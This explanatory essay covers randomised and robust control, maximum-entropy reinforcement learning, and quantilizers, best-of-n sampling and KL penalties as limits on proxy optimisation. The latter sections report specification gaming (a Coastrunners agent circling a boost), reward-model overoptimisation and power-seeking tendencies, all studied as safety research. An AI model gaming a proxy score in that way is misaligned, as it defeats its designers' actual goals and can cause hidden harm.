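A *controller* is a policy that steers a system, such as a robot's joints or a heating valve. Its actions are usually amounts, such as how much force to apply, so an engineer can randomise it by adding a small random number, called *noise*, to each action. Whether this limits harm depends on how the engineer measures harm.

### A push in an unknown direction

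Suppose a system is at 1 and should be at 0. A push of size u moves it to 1 + bu, where b is either 1 or −1 and the designer doesn't know which. If her loss is the squared distance from 0, a fixed push u can cost her (1 + |u|)², so her best fixed choice is not to push, for a loss of 1. If a fair coin decides between pushes of v and −v, her expected loss is the same for both signs of b:

`½(1 + v)² + ½(1 − v)² = 1 + v²`

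The noise adds v² and brings nothing in return.

Now suppose the system is a vehicle that must land on a pad, and the only harm is missing the pad by ending more than 0.5 from 0. Every fixed push misses under at least one sign, and not pushing misses under both. Choosing between pushes of 1 and −1 by coin toss takes the vehicle to 0 or 2 with equal probability, so it misses half the time whichever sign is true. No policy has a lower worst-case chance of missing, because if both signs are equally likely, any push succeeds at most half the time.

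Under squared loss, which is convex, not pushing is at least as good as picking one of the two pushes at random, because not pushing is their average. A loss that counts only whether the pad is missed is not convex, and under it not pushing is the only choice that always fails.

The two measures diverge further if the designer repeats the toss, each time pushing by the current distance from 0. Each toss either brings the vehicle to 0 or doubles its distance. After ten tosses, the chance that it is still off the pad is 1 in 1,024, but in that case it is 1,024 away, so the expected squared distance is also 1,024. If b stays the same, she should toss only once, because the first result reveals the sign of b.

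### Action noise under a quadratic cost

The squared-loss result holds for a large class of controllers. In a *linear system*, the next state is

`next x = Ax + Bu + w`

where x is a list of numbers describing the state, u is the action and w is a random disturbance with mean zero. A standard controller sets u = −Kx, and engineers call K its *gain*. A *quadratic cost* adds up weighted squares of the state and the action, xᵀQx + uᵀRu.

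Suppose the designer adds noise with mean zero and covariance Σ to every action, drawing it afresh at each step. The long-run average cost then rises by

`trace of Σ(R + BᵀPB)`

where xᵀPx is the total future cost of starting at x if no further disturbance occurs. The term with R is the cost of the extra effort, and the term with P is the cost of the deviations that the noise causes later. Everything else averages to zero, because the noise is independent of the state. Neither term can be negative, so noise never lowers the cost under any model that the gain keeps stable, and it can't lower the worst case over those models either.

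For example, suppose the state x is a single number that becomes x + bu + w at the next step, where u is the control input and w is a disturbance with variance 1. The controller has a gain of 0.8, the cost is x², and b may be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

| b | Average cost without noise | Average cost with noise of variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| 1.5 | 1.04 | 1.63 |

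### Noise that reveals the system

Engineers often accept this drawback because adding noise can help them learn how the system responds. Suppose next x = ax + bu + w and the designer knows neither a nor b. If she uses u = −kx, the next state is (a − bk)x + w, so she can learn only a − bk from her records. With k = 0.8, a system with a = 1 and b = 1 looks the same as one with a = 1.8 and b = 2, because both multiply the state by 0.2 at every step. If she raises k to 1.5, the first system multiplies the state by −0.5 and settles, while the second multiplies it by −1.2 and becomes unstable.

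A *probing signal* is noise used to tell such cases apart. If she adds noise with standard deviation v to the actions for n steps, she can estimate b with a standard error of about σ/(v√n), where σ is the standard deviation of the disturbance. With σ = 1, v = 0.5 and n = 400, the standard error is about 0.1. In the table, this noise adds 0.26 to the cost per step for the system with a = 1 and b = 1, or about 104 over the 400 steps. She can stop adding noise once the estimate is precise enough.

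Probing also changes the answer for the push in an unknown direction, even with a squared loss. Suppose the designer gets two pushes, each followed by a disturbance with standard deviation 0.1, and the loss counts the squared distance after both. She makes a small first push, infers the sign of b from whether the system ends up above or below 1, and then pushes the whole remaining distance.

| First push | Worst-case expected loss over two steps |
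|---|---|
| None, and none afterwards | 2.03 |
| Always 0.2 | 1.54 |
| 0.2 or −0.2, by coin toss | 1.15 |

Choosing between the two probes with a coin flip lowers the loss here because their average is no push, which provides no information. Most of the gain comes from probing, and the rest comes from randomising the sign.

### Sampling models when designing a controller

A designer can also use randomness before the controller runs. In the *scenario approach*, she draws N models independently from a probability distribution over the uncertain parameters and computes the best controller that stays within its limits under all N. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) sets out the method for convex problems with a unique solution. The resulting controller can be deterministic, since the method uses randomness only to choose the models.

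*A Convex Optimization Approach for Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) gives a sufficient number of samples. With the symbols changed slightly, it is

`N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)`

where d is the number of quantities the designer has to choose, ε is the probability of the models under which the controller may break its limits, and β is the chance that unlucky draws void this guarantee. With d = 5, ε = 1 per cent and β = one in a million, she needs 3,764 models. Accepting a β of one in a thousand would reduce this only to 2,382, so high confidence is cheap. Rare failures are expensive, because an ε of 0.1 per cent requires 37,632 models. So are complicated controllers. In the 2022 paper, d is n(m + n)T² for n state variables, m inputs and T time steps. With two state variables, one input and ten steps, d is 600 and N is 122,764.

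A finite sample is enough because only a few of the sampled models affect the solution. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) notes that at most d of them are "support constraints", those whose removal would improve the solution. Suppose the designer draws one more model after finishing. Her controller can break its limits under this model only if the model is a support constraint among all N + 1. All N + 1 models are equally likely to be support constraints, so the chance that the new one is a support constraint is at most d/(N + 1), or 0.13 per cent in the first example. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) points out that without convexity the number of support constraints has no such bound, so the designer can't know in advance how many samples are needed.

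The guarantee applies to a fraction of models, weighted by a distribution that the designer must trust. If b has the wrong sign with a probability of one in 10,000, 3,764 draws have only a 31 per cent chance of including that case. A controller that fails in that case would still satisfy the 1 per cent guarantee. Drawing enough samples to cover such rare cases is often impractical. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) proposes scaling the constraints of the sampled problem, which needs exponentially fewer samples under a mild assumption about the distribution.

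### Training in randomised simulators

For many robots, nobody can write down equations simple enough for these methods. Engineers instead use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called an *agent* improves its policy by trial and error. The random changes of friction and weight mentioned earlier are called *domain randomisation*, and engineers hope that the real robot will resemble some of the simulated versions.

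Eysenbach and Levine (2021) point out in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that domain randomisation maximises the average reward across environments, whereas a robust method maximises the lowest. Suppose a robot can take long steps, which carry it 10 metres on a dry floor and 0 on ice, or short steps, which carry it 6 metres on both. If 20 per cent of the simulated floors are icy, long steps average 8 metres, so training favours them despite their worst case of 0. Short steps have the higher average only if more than 40 per cent of the floors are icy. If the agent could sense the ice, it could learn to switch between long and short steps.

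The mix of simulators therefore acts as a prior, and the difficult ones need enough weight in it.

### Training with disturbed actions

An engineer can also disturb the agent's actions during training, either at random or through an adversary that learns to do damage. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, studied two kinds of disturbance. In the first, an adversary takes over and picks the whole action with probability α, which resembles a sudden shove to a robot. In the second, the adversary perturbs every action, so the robot carries out (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action and ā is the adversary's. This resembles a constant force on the robot, such as extra weight.

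With takeovers, some deterministic policy is always optimal. At each step, either the agent's action or the adversary's takes effect, so the expected value is a weighted average of two separate terms and the agent can maximise its own term. The takeover problem is also a robust MDP with a convex rectangular uncertainty set.

With perturbations, the two actions combine and the agent may have to randomise. For example, let actions range from −1 to 1, let α be 0.2, and let the reward be the square of the action the robot carries out. If the agent always picks 1, the adversary picks −1, the robot carries out 0.6 and the reward is 0.36. If the agent picks 1 or −1 by a fair coin flip, and the adversary doesn't see the result before choosing its own action ā, the expected reward is 0.64 + 0.04ā², which is never below 0.64.

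However, in their experiments Tessler and colleagues trained deterministic policies for both forms, and acknowledged that this is suboptimal for perturbations. They used robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo and tuned their settings on one of them, a one-legged hopper, with five training runs per setting. They then tested the policies without the adversary, on robots with masses that had not occurred in training. On most robots, both forms did better than ordinary training, even without any disturbance. On the pole-balancing task, the takeover form did worse, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task.

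*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) developed the takeover form further and related it to uncertainty sets based on *total variation*, the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. For perturbations, Nie, Fu and colleagues removed the trained adversary in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025). Their agent keeps two estimates of future reward, an ordinary one and one that assumes the most damaging small perturbation at every later step, and improves its policy using a weighted sum of the two.

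They compared this with ordinary training, training under random action noise, and the 2019 methods, using at least ten training runs for each. Each table cell gives the average total reward without disturbance, then the reward under the strongest attack they tried.

| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Random action noise | Trained adversary (2019) | Worst-case estimate (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
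| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

Training with random noise raised the reward under attack for three of the four robots and barely changed it for the fourth. It was less reliable in a separate test with policies that randomise, where it lowered Walker2d's reward under the strongest attack from 1,319 to 899. Nie and colleagues call the improvement from noise modest and unstable.

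The weak results for the trained adversary conflict with the 2019 finding that it also helps undisturbed robots. Nie and colleagues report the better of the two 2019 methods in every cell, so an unlucky choice between them can't explain the difference. The two studies used different underlying algorithms, and Tessler and colleagues warned that small changes in the settings could radically change the results for perturbations. Neither result will necessarily carry over to another robot.

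### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

The methods so far use noise in training and can leave the finished policy deterministic. *Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* instead rewards the policy for being random. The agent maximises

`expected sum over all steps of [ reward + τ × entropy ]`

where *entropy* measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. It is 0 for a certain choice and ln 2, or about 0.69, for a fair coin. The *entropy coefficient* τ sets how much randomness is worth. In a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(reward/τ), so good actions are likely but no action has zero probability.

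An example from Eysenbach and Levine shows how this relates to worst cases. One action pays 2 and another pays 1. With τ = 1, the best policy takes them with probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent. Now let an adversary who knows these probabilities lower the rewards by d₁ and d₂, subject to

`e^d₁ + e^d₂ ≤ 2`

Leaving both rewards alone uses the whole budget, so the adversary can lower one of them only by raising the other. For any policy, the worst expected reward the adversary can cause is

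`expected reward + entropy − ln 2`

This is the maximum-entropy objective minus a constant, so the policy that is best for one is also best for the other.

| Policy | Expected reward, original rewards | Expected reward, worst allowed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better action | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 73 and 27 per cent | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Fair coin | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The worst case for the 73:27 policy is a reward of 1.62 for each action. Every policy earns 1.62 in that case, so none can guarantee more. As in the driver's problem, mixing the actions helps because anything that harms one must favour the other.

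*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) had already connected entropy with adversarial rewards. It also considered an agent that repeats a task until it succeeds, without remembering what it has tried. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 90 per cent and otherwise in the right one. An agent that always looks in the left jar will never find the cookie if it is in the right one. The best policy without memory chooses each jar in proportion to the square root of its probability, here 75 and 25 per cent, and needs 1.6 tries on average. An agent with memory would look left and then right, and would need 1.1 tries on average.

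### Which disturbances the proof covers

Changes in the dynamics are harder to handle than changes in the reward. In their 2021 paper, Eysenbach and Levine prove that maximum-entropy training also maximises a lower bound on the worst-case total reward when both can change. The proof first shows that robustness to changed rewards implies robustness to changed dynamics, and then applies the result for rewards. For tasks of T steps with positive rewards r, the bound is

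`worst-case total reward ≥ exp( J + ln T )`

where J is the maximum-entropy objective under the original dynamics, computed with a different and more pessimistic reward:

`(1/T) ln r + entropy of the next state`

The covered set contains dynamics that don't make previously likely transitions too unlikely. The adversary's budget limits the average change, so it can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. The budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy, so raising the entropy coefficient enlarges the covered set. In one of the paper's examples, where the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus noise, the covered changes include a constant push β as long as β²/2 does not exceed the budget minus a fixed amount, so a budget below that amount covers no push.

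Several conditions limit the use of this proof:

- An agent trained on the reward r has no such guarantee for r itself, because the bound requires training on the pessimistic reward.
- The pessimistic reward depends on how random each transition is, which is difficult to estimate unless the randomness is the same everywhere.
- The covered set differs from the sets that robust control normally uses, and nobody has shown how they relate.
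- The true worst case may be well above the bound, so the policy that maximises the bound need not be the most robust one.

Their experiments support the idea in simulation. In one task, a robot arm pushes a puck to a goal, and the experimenters put a new obstacle in its way after training. The policy from ordinary training always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, whereas the maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got past it. In another task, the robot inserts a peg into a hole, and the experimenters searched for the most damaging displacement of the hole. Both policies succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did. When the experimenters moved the puck in the middle of a run, only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient handled the larger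 shifts. When they changed the robots' masses, maximum-entropy training with a large coefficient did at least about as well as the 2019 methods with a trained adversary, and it is much simpler.

The obstacle test favours randomising, since a policy with many routes is likely to have one that stays open. The test also requires the robot to keep randomising after training. Eysenbach and Levine observed in 2019 that many papers on maximum-entropy training test a deterministic version of the finished policy. The guarantee does not apply if a designer deploys that version.

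More recent work has narrowed the claims. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which tests policies on noisy observations, says the reasons for their robustness are still not well understood. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that entropy bonuses cannot solve robust problems with general uncertainty about the transitions, and may worsen results for a designer who wants to avoid risk.

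### Planning against modelled disturbances

Some recent planners look for the worst plausible outcome of each action instead of adding noise. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what a robot's camera will show after an action. An adversary can alter these predictions, but only within limits set from recorded runs, so that it can't introduce impossible events. The robot then takes the action whose worst plausible outcome is best.

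One of their tests resembles the push in an unknown direction. A simulated car must avoid a circular area, but its steering reverses at random from one step to the next, so learning the steering direction once doesn't help. Turning away from the area may steer the car into it, but driving straight is safe under every reversal if the car isn't already heading there. The robust choice is again the blend of a left and a right turn, which here means driving straight, and it requires no randomisation.

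A safety system based on ordinary predictions failed in 11.4 per cent of 1,000 test runs, while the robust one failed in 3.8 per cent. Half of the runs would have ended in the area under the worst disturbances. When random shifts in position replaced the reversals, the ordinary system failed in 21.8 per cent of runs and the robust one in 2.1 per cent. With the reversals, however, the robust system wrongly classed 3.7 per cent of safe states as unsafe, compared with 0.6 per cent for the ordinary one. On a real robot arm, the same approach cut failures from 44 to 13 per cent. In another use, the robot's usual policy proposed several random action sequences and the planner chose the one with the best worst-case outcome, which raised the success rate from 35 to 70 per cent.

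*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) modifies Monte-Carlo planning, which simulates many futures before each move. The modified version values each action under the worst transition probabilities within a fixed distance of the simulator's, and takes the action with the highest value. Its uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, so randomising would not improve its worst-case performance.

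They tested it on Frozen Lake, a game in which the player must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The planner's model had 30 per cent of moves slipping, and they varied the true share. The table gives the percentage of successes over 100 random seeds for the standard method and for three ways of measuring the distance between models.

| True share of slips | Standard planner | Total variation | Chi-squared | Wasserstein |
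|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 18 | 55 | 58 |
| 30% | 10 | 12 | 35 | 32 |
| 50% | 7 | 8 | 18 | 20 |

The planner's assumption was correct at 30 per cent, so the large gain there can't come from protection against a wrong model. Dam and colleagues suggest that worst-case planning leads to more careful moves in general. The total variation version hardly beat the standard planner, so the shape of the uncertainty set mattered more than planning for the worst case.

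### Noise near a hazard

Action noise is most dangerous where one bad action is irreversible. If a robot walks along a ledge and noise gives it a 1 per cent chance of a fatal slip at each step, its chance of falling within 100 steps is

`1 − 0.99^100 = 63%`

To keep this chance below 1 per cent, the designer must reduce the risk per step to about 0.01 per cent. If the noise is normally distributed, the edge is 2.33 standard deviations away at a 1 per cent risk per step and 3.72 away at 0.01 per cent, so the designer needs to cut the noise by only 37 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a small increase in noise can make a fall likely on a walk that was previously safe.

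*SafeExplorer* (2026) measured how noise affects a simulated running robot trained with a method in which a recovery policy can step in. The experimenters added noise to every action and retrained the robot with different amounts of it, ten times for each of the first three settings below.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average reward | Average number of falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 | 164 |
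| 0.05 | 4,212 | 182 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 | 388 |
| 0.20 | 1,863 | 1,659 |

The number of falls varied so much between runs that the rise from 164 to 388 is uncertain, but the reward clearly dropped. At 0.20, the noise was about as large as the recovery policy's actions, and the method stopped working.

Noise does less damage if its amount depends on the state. In a navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine compared a maximum-entropy policy with an ordinary policy plus constant noise. The maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic while it passed costly areas and became more random in open space, where it could often get around a new obstacle. Constant noise also got the ordinary policy around the obstacle, but only by letting it stray into the costly areas.

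An entropy bonus can teach an agent to avoid places where few actions are safe, such as ledges. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) explains that the agent earns a smaller bonus in those places. Its experiments suggest that combining the bonus with penalties for failure lets agents operate safely under stronger action noise than they faced in training.

The penalties for fatal actions have to be large. When a maximum-entropy policy chooses between a safe action and a fatal one, the fatal action's total value must be 9.2τ lower to keep its probability at 0.01 per cent, where τ is the entropy coefficient. Raising τ widens the range of disturbances the policy can withstand, but also requires a larger penalty to keep the same risk. No finite penalty reduces the probability to zero, so if even one fatal action is unacceptable, the designer has to block it before the policy samples an action.

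## Sampling instead of maximising when the objective is doubtful

An agent that copes with ice and obstacles can still do harm if its reward measures the wrong thing. A *proxy objective* is a measurable score that a system pursues in place of what its designers want, such as points in a racing game instead of a finished race. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a program that got its best score in one such game, Coastrunners, by circling a single boost without completing the course. In another case, simulated creatures that evolved to walk reached their highest speed by growing large legs and falling over.

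Picking the top-scoring action makes such failures more likely. An action's score is its true value plus an error, and either can make the score high. Suppose a program chooses among 1,000 actions whose values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top score is about 4.6 on average, and half of that is error, so the chosen action is still good, but not as good as its score suggests. But if one disastrous action also has a score of 10, the program will almost certainly choose it. Searching more thoroughly only makes the program more likely to find that action.

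### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a remedy in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarised in advance. It requires a *base distribution*, a distribution over actions that the designer trusts to be fairly safe. For example, she could weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. A *quantilizer* then samples from the best-scoring fraction q of this distribution:

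1. Rank the actions by score.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their base probabilities add up to q.
3. Draw one of these actions, with probabilities in proportion to their base probabilities.

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a. The quantilizer takes each kept action with probability D(a)/q and never takes the others. (If the last kept action would push the total base probability above q, it gets only the remaining probability.) With q = 1 the quantilizer copies the base distribution, and as q shrinks it approaches always taking the top-scoring action in the base distribution.

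Suppose one action would cost 1,000 and has a base probability of 0.001. The proxy leaves out this cost and ranks the action first.

| Policy | Probability of the disastrous action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.001 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Maximiser | 1 | 1,000 |

If the proxy ranked the action lower, a quantilizer might never take it, so at q = 0.1 this action adds at most 10 to the expected harm.

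### A bound for every hidden cost

The same limit holds for any cost the proxy leaves out, as long as the cost is never negative. A quantilizer takes no action with probability above D(a)/q. Multiplying by the cost c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

`expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a) / q = (base distribution's expected cost) / q`

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of action a. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are costly. If she is confident that the base distribution costs at most k on average, her uncertainty set contains every non-negative cost function with that average, and the quantilizer's worst-case expected cost is at most k/q.

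The base distribution's CVaR at level q is a tighter bound on the expected cost, because raising probabilities by a factor of at most 1/q can at worst concentrate them on the costliest fraction q of the base distribution's outcomes. In the example, both bounds are 10. If every action cost exactly 1, the simple bound would still be 10, but the CVaR would be 1.

No policy with the same guarantee as the quantilizer has a higher expected score. If a policy takes some action a with probability above D(a)/q, and all the hidden harm falls on that action, the policy's expected harm is more than 1/q times the base distribution's, so the guarantee fails. Every policy with the guarantee must therefore give each action a probability of at most D(a)/q. The quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible under this cap because it starts with the highest-scoring action and gives each action in turn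 as much probability as the cap allows, until the probabilities sum to 1.

### Whether the draw or the cap protects

The guarantee depends on the cap. To see what the random draw contributes, suppose the base distribution chooses among 1,000 plans with equal probability, and their hidden harm averages 1 unit per plan. In the worst case, a single plan causes all 1,000 units of harm.

| Policy | Random? | Largest rise above base probability | Worst-case expected cost |
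|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the base distribution | Yes | 1 times | 1 |
| Equal draw from the 100 top-scoring plans | Yes | 10 times | 10 |
| Top-scoring plan 99% of the time, otherwise copy the base | Yes | 990 times | 990 |
| Always the top-scoring plan | No | 1,000 times | 1,000 |
| Equal draw from 100 plans that the base never uses | Yes | No limit | No limit |

Sampling without the cap is not enough, because two of the random policies give little or no protection. But when every plan is rare, a policy can respect the cap only by spreading its probability over many plans, so it has to sample.

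Sampling is unnecessary when the chosen action is common. If people take an action half the time, always taking it can at most double the expected hidden harm. At the other extreme, Carey points out that every single action in a continuous range has a base probability of zero. There is then no limit on the harm from a rule that settles on one action, even if the rule chose it by weighing the score against closeness to human demonstrations.

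A designer who knows where the errors are does not need to sample at random. If she knows that only the top 0.1 per cent of plans are dangerous, she can avoid them by always choosing the plan ranked 2 per cent from the top.

### Choosing the base distribution

The designer should choose the base distribution first, because the bound is only a multiple of its expected harm. Records of human decisions can help her estimate that harm, but estimating the probability of a rare disaster takes a lot of data. If 3,000 independent decisions contain no disaster, she can be 95 per cent confident that its base probability is below 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could still cause it up to 1 per cent of the time. To lower this limit to 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, she needs about 30,000 decisions without a disaster.

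A uniform distribution over everything a system could do is easy to specify, but it has no record of safe use. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizing from a uniform base, among other decision rules. It argues that, in general, decision rules tend to lead to power-seeking when a change of objective can easily redirect them, so sampling at random from the best-scoring options may not prevent it.

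The cap also limits how often a quantilizer can succeed. If people solve a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that solves it half the time needs a q of at most two in a million. Its hidden costs could then be 500,000 times those of the base distribution. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well, and offer little protection on tasks far beyond human ability.

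A quantilizer can also lose hidden benefits. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good. People who choose among them without knowing this do no net harm on average. But if the proxy happens to favour the harmful half, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does 100 units of harm every time. The bound still holds because it counts only the harm, which averages 50 under the base distribution, and ignores the good that the quantilizer no longer does.

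Carey works out which strategy has the best guarantee in such cases. He splits true performance into the proxy score and a hidden part, which he assumes averages at least −k under the base distribution.

| Limits on the hidden part | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizer | Its average score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximiser or base distribution, whichever guarantees more | Top score − c, or base distribution's average score − k |
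| None | Base distribution | Its average score − k |

In the last row, every strategy except an exact copy of the base distribution has an unlimited worst-case loss. A quantilizer is therefore the best choice only if actions can't turn out much better than their scores. This is plausible when the score already counts all the benefits and leaves out only side effects.

### Choosing q

A smaller q brings a higher score but also a larger possible cost. Suppose the base distribution's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, in the same units as the cost. The best-scoring fraction q then averages 100 − 50q, so the guaranteed result is

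`100 − 50q − k/q`

The guaranteed value is highest at q = √(k/50). With k = 1, as in the example, the best q is about 0.14 and the guaranteed value is 85.9, compared with 49 for copying the base distribution. At q = 0.01, it is slightly less than zero.

The designer rarely knows k exactly, but a moderate mistake does limited damage. If k is really 4 and she uses q = 0.14, she guarantees 64.6 instead of the 71.7 that q = 0.28 would guarantee. Possible hidden benefits matter more. If an action can turn out up to 5 better than its score, q = 0.1 guarantees only 40 by Carey's formula, which is less than copying the base distribution guarantees. The best q rises to about 0.35, which guarantees 70.

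### Choosing what to sample

The last choice is whether to quantilize each step or the plan as a whole. Suppose an operator opens each of five valves one time in ten, independently, and a pipe bursts if all five are open. Under this base distribution, the pipe bursts once in 100,000 runs. If the proxy rewards open valves, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 at each step opens every valve and always bursts the pipe. Each step can raise the probability of an outcome tenfold, so five steps can raise it by a factor of 100,000.

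If the designer instead quantilizes once over complete plans with q = 0.1, the probability of a burst rises at most tenfold, to one in 10,000. According to MIRI, Taylor also shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Sampling complete plans requires a base distribution over them, which may be hard to obtain. A plan can be a whole policy, including its reactions to events, and Carey treats such a policy as the "action" to sample. If only single steps are available, the designer can divide the allowance among them. A q of 0.63 at each of five steps gives a total factor of about 10. She can keep q = 0.1 at every step only if each step's hidden cost depends on that step alone, so that no combination of harmless steps is dangerous.

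### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models often use a simpler method called *best-of-n sampling*. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes it as generating n answers and keeping the one that a *reward model*, a network usually trained to predict human ratings, scores highest. An answer can be chosen only if at least one of the n draws produces it, which happens with at most n times its base probability. Best-of-n therefore has the same cap on each answer's probability as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and its expected hidden cost is at most n times that of the base distribution.

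Best-of-10 scores lower than a quantilizer with the same guarantee. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, best-of-10 averages 91 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 95. The next table subtracts the expected hidden cost from the average score, with the disastrous action again ranked first.

| n | Best-of-n | Quantilizer with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 4 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
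| 10 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| 30 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| 100 | 3.8 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | −532 | −900 |

Both columns rise and then fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites 2023 work on language models in which performance followed the same pattern as n grew. The average proxy score rises all the way down the table, so a designer can't use it to find the turning point.

A designer can approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.1 by drawing 1,000 answers and returning one of the best 100 at random. A much smaller q would take far more computation, so she would want to train a network to produce such answers directly. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

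### Penalising divergence from the base

Another common method trains the policy itself to score highly but charges it for moving away from the base distribution. It measures the distance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average logarithm of how far the policy has raised or lowered each action's probability:

`KL(P, D) = Σ P(a) ln( P(a) / D(a) )`

Here P(a) is the trained policy's probability of action a. Training then maximises

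`expected score − β × KL(P, D)`

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative for each action to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. The result is

`P(a) proportional to D(a) × e^(score(a)/β)`

With a uniform base distribution, this is the maximum-entropy policy from the previous section.

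*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base distribution as the prior and the score as evidence. In these terms, the method can fail because a large enough error in an action's score outweighs any nonzero prior probability.

In the running example, a penalty of β = 10 gives almost the same result as best-of-10. The policy averages a score of 90 and takes the disastrous action about 1 per cent of the time. But this depends on the proxy giving that action a score of about 100. If the score were 200, the policy would take the action 99.5 per cent of the time. The quantilizer and best-of-n would behave as before, because they use only the ranking of the scores.

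| Method | Probability of an action | Largest rise above base probability |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | D(a)/q within the best-scoring fraction q | 1/q times |
| Best-of-n | Chance of having the highest score among n draws | n times |
| KL penalty | Proportional to D(a) × e^(score(a)/β) | Depends on the scores; no limit if they have none |

Limiting the average divergence instead of penalising it doesn't restore the cap. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. Another policy with the same divergence can take the disastrous action 43 per cent of the time, which makes the expected harm about 430 instead of 10. Because the divergence is an average, a policy can raise one action's probability 430-fold if it keeps the rest close enough to the base distribution.

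### Heavy-tailed errors

The problem is worst when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Otherwise, errors are *light-tailed*. Suppose an action drawn from the base distribution has an error greater than x with probability 1/x², which is a heavy tail. Now consider a policy that samples from the base distribution, except that with a small probability ε it picks an action whose error exceeds x.

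| Error exceeds | Base probability | New probability ε | Gain in average score, at least | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | about 10 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | about 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 0.02 |

The score rises without limit while the divergence falls towards zero, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the rise in probability, adding roughly ε × 2 ln x, while the score gains ε × x. A normally distributed error doesn't allow this, because its tail falls so fast that the divergence grows like ε × x²/2 and soon exceeds the gain in score.

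Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, some policies score arbitrarily high while being no more useful than the base model. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty for diverging from the base model makes the best policies arbitrarily useful. They measured the tails of reward models with an adapted search method and found results consistent with light tails. However, they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

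A high score with no extra usefulness is wasteful, but it becomes disastrous if the harm grows with the error. This would happen if the score counted money earned and the error were money taken from customers. The expected harm would then rise with the score, to about 1,000 in the last row, although the divergence is only 0.02.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would raise the probability of those one-in-a-trillion actions to at most one in 100 billion. If the errors start at 1, the harm averages 2 under the base distribution, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 20. This bound becomes infinite if the tail is heavy enough. For example, if the probability of an error larger than x is 1/x instead of 1/x², the average harm under the base distribution is infinite.

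### When the base policy is only an imitation

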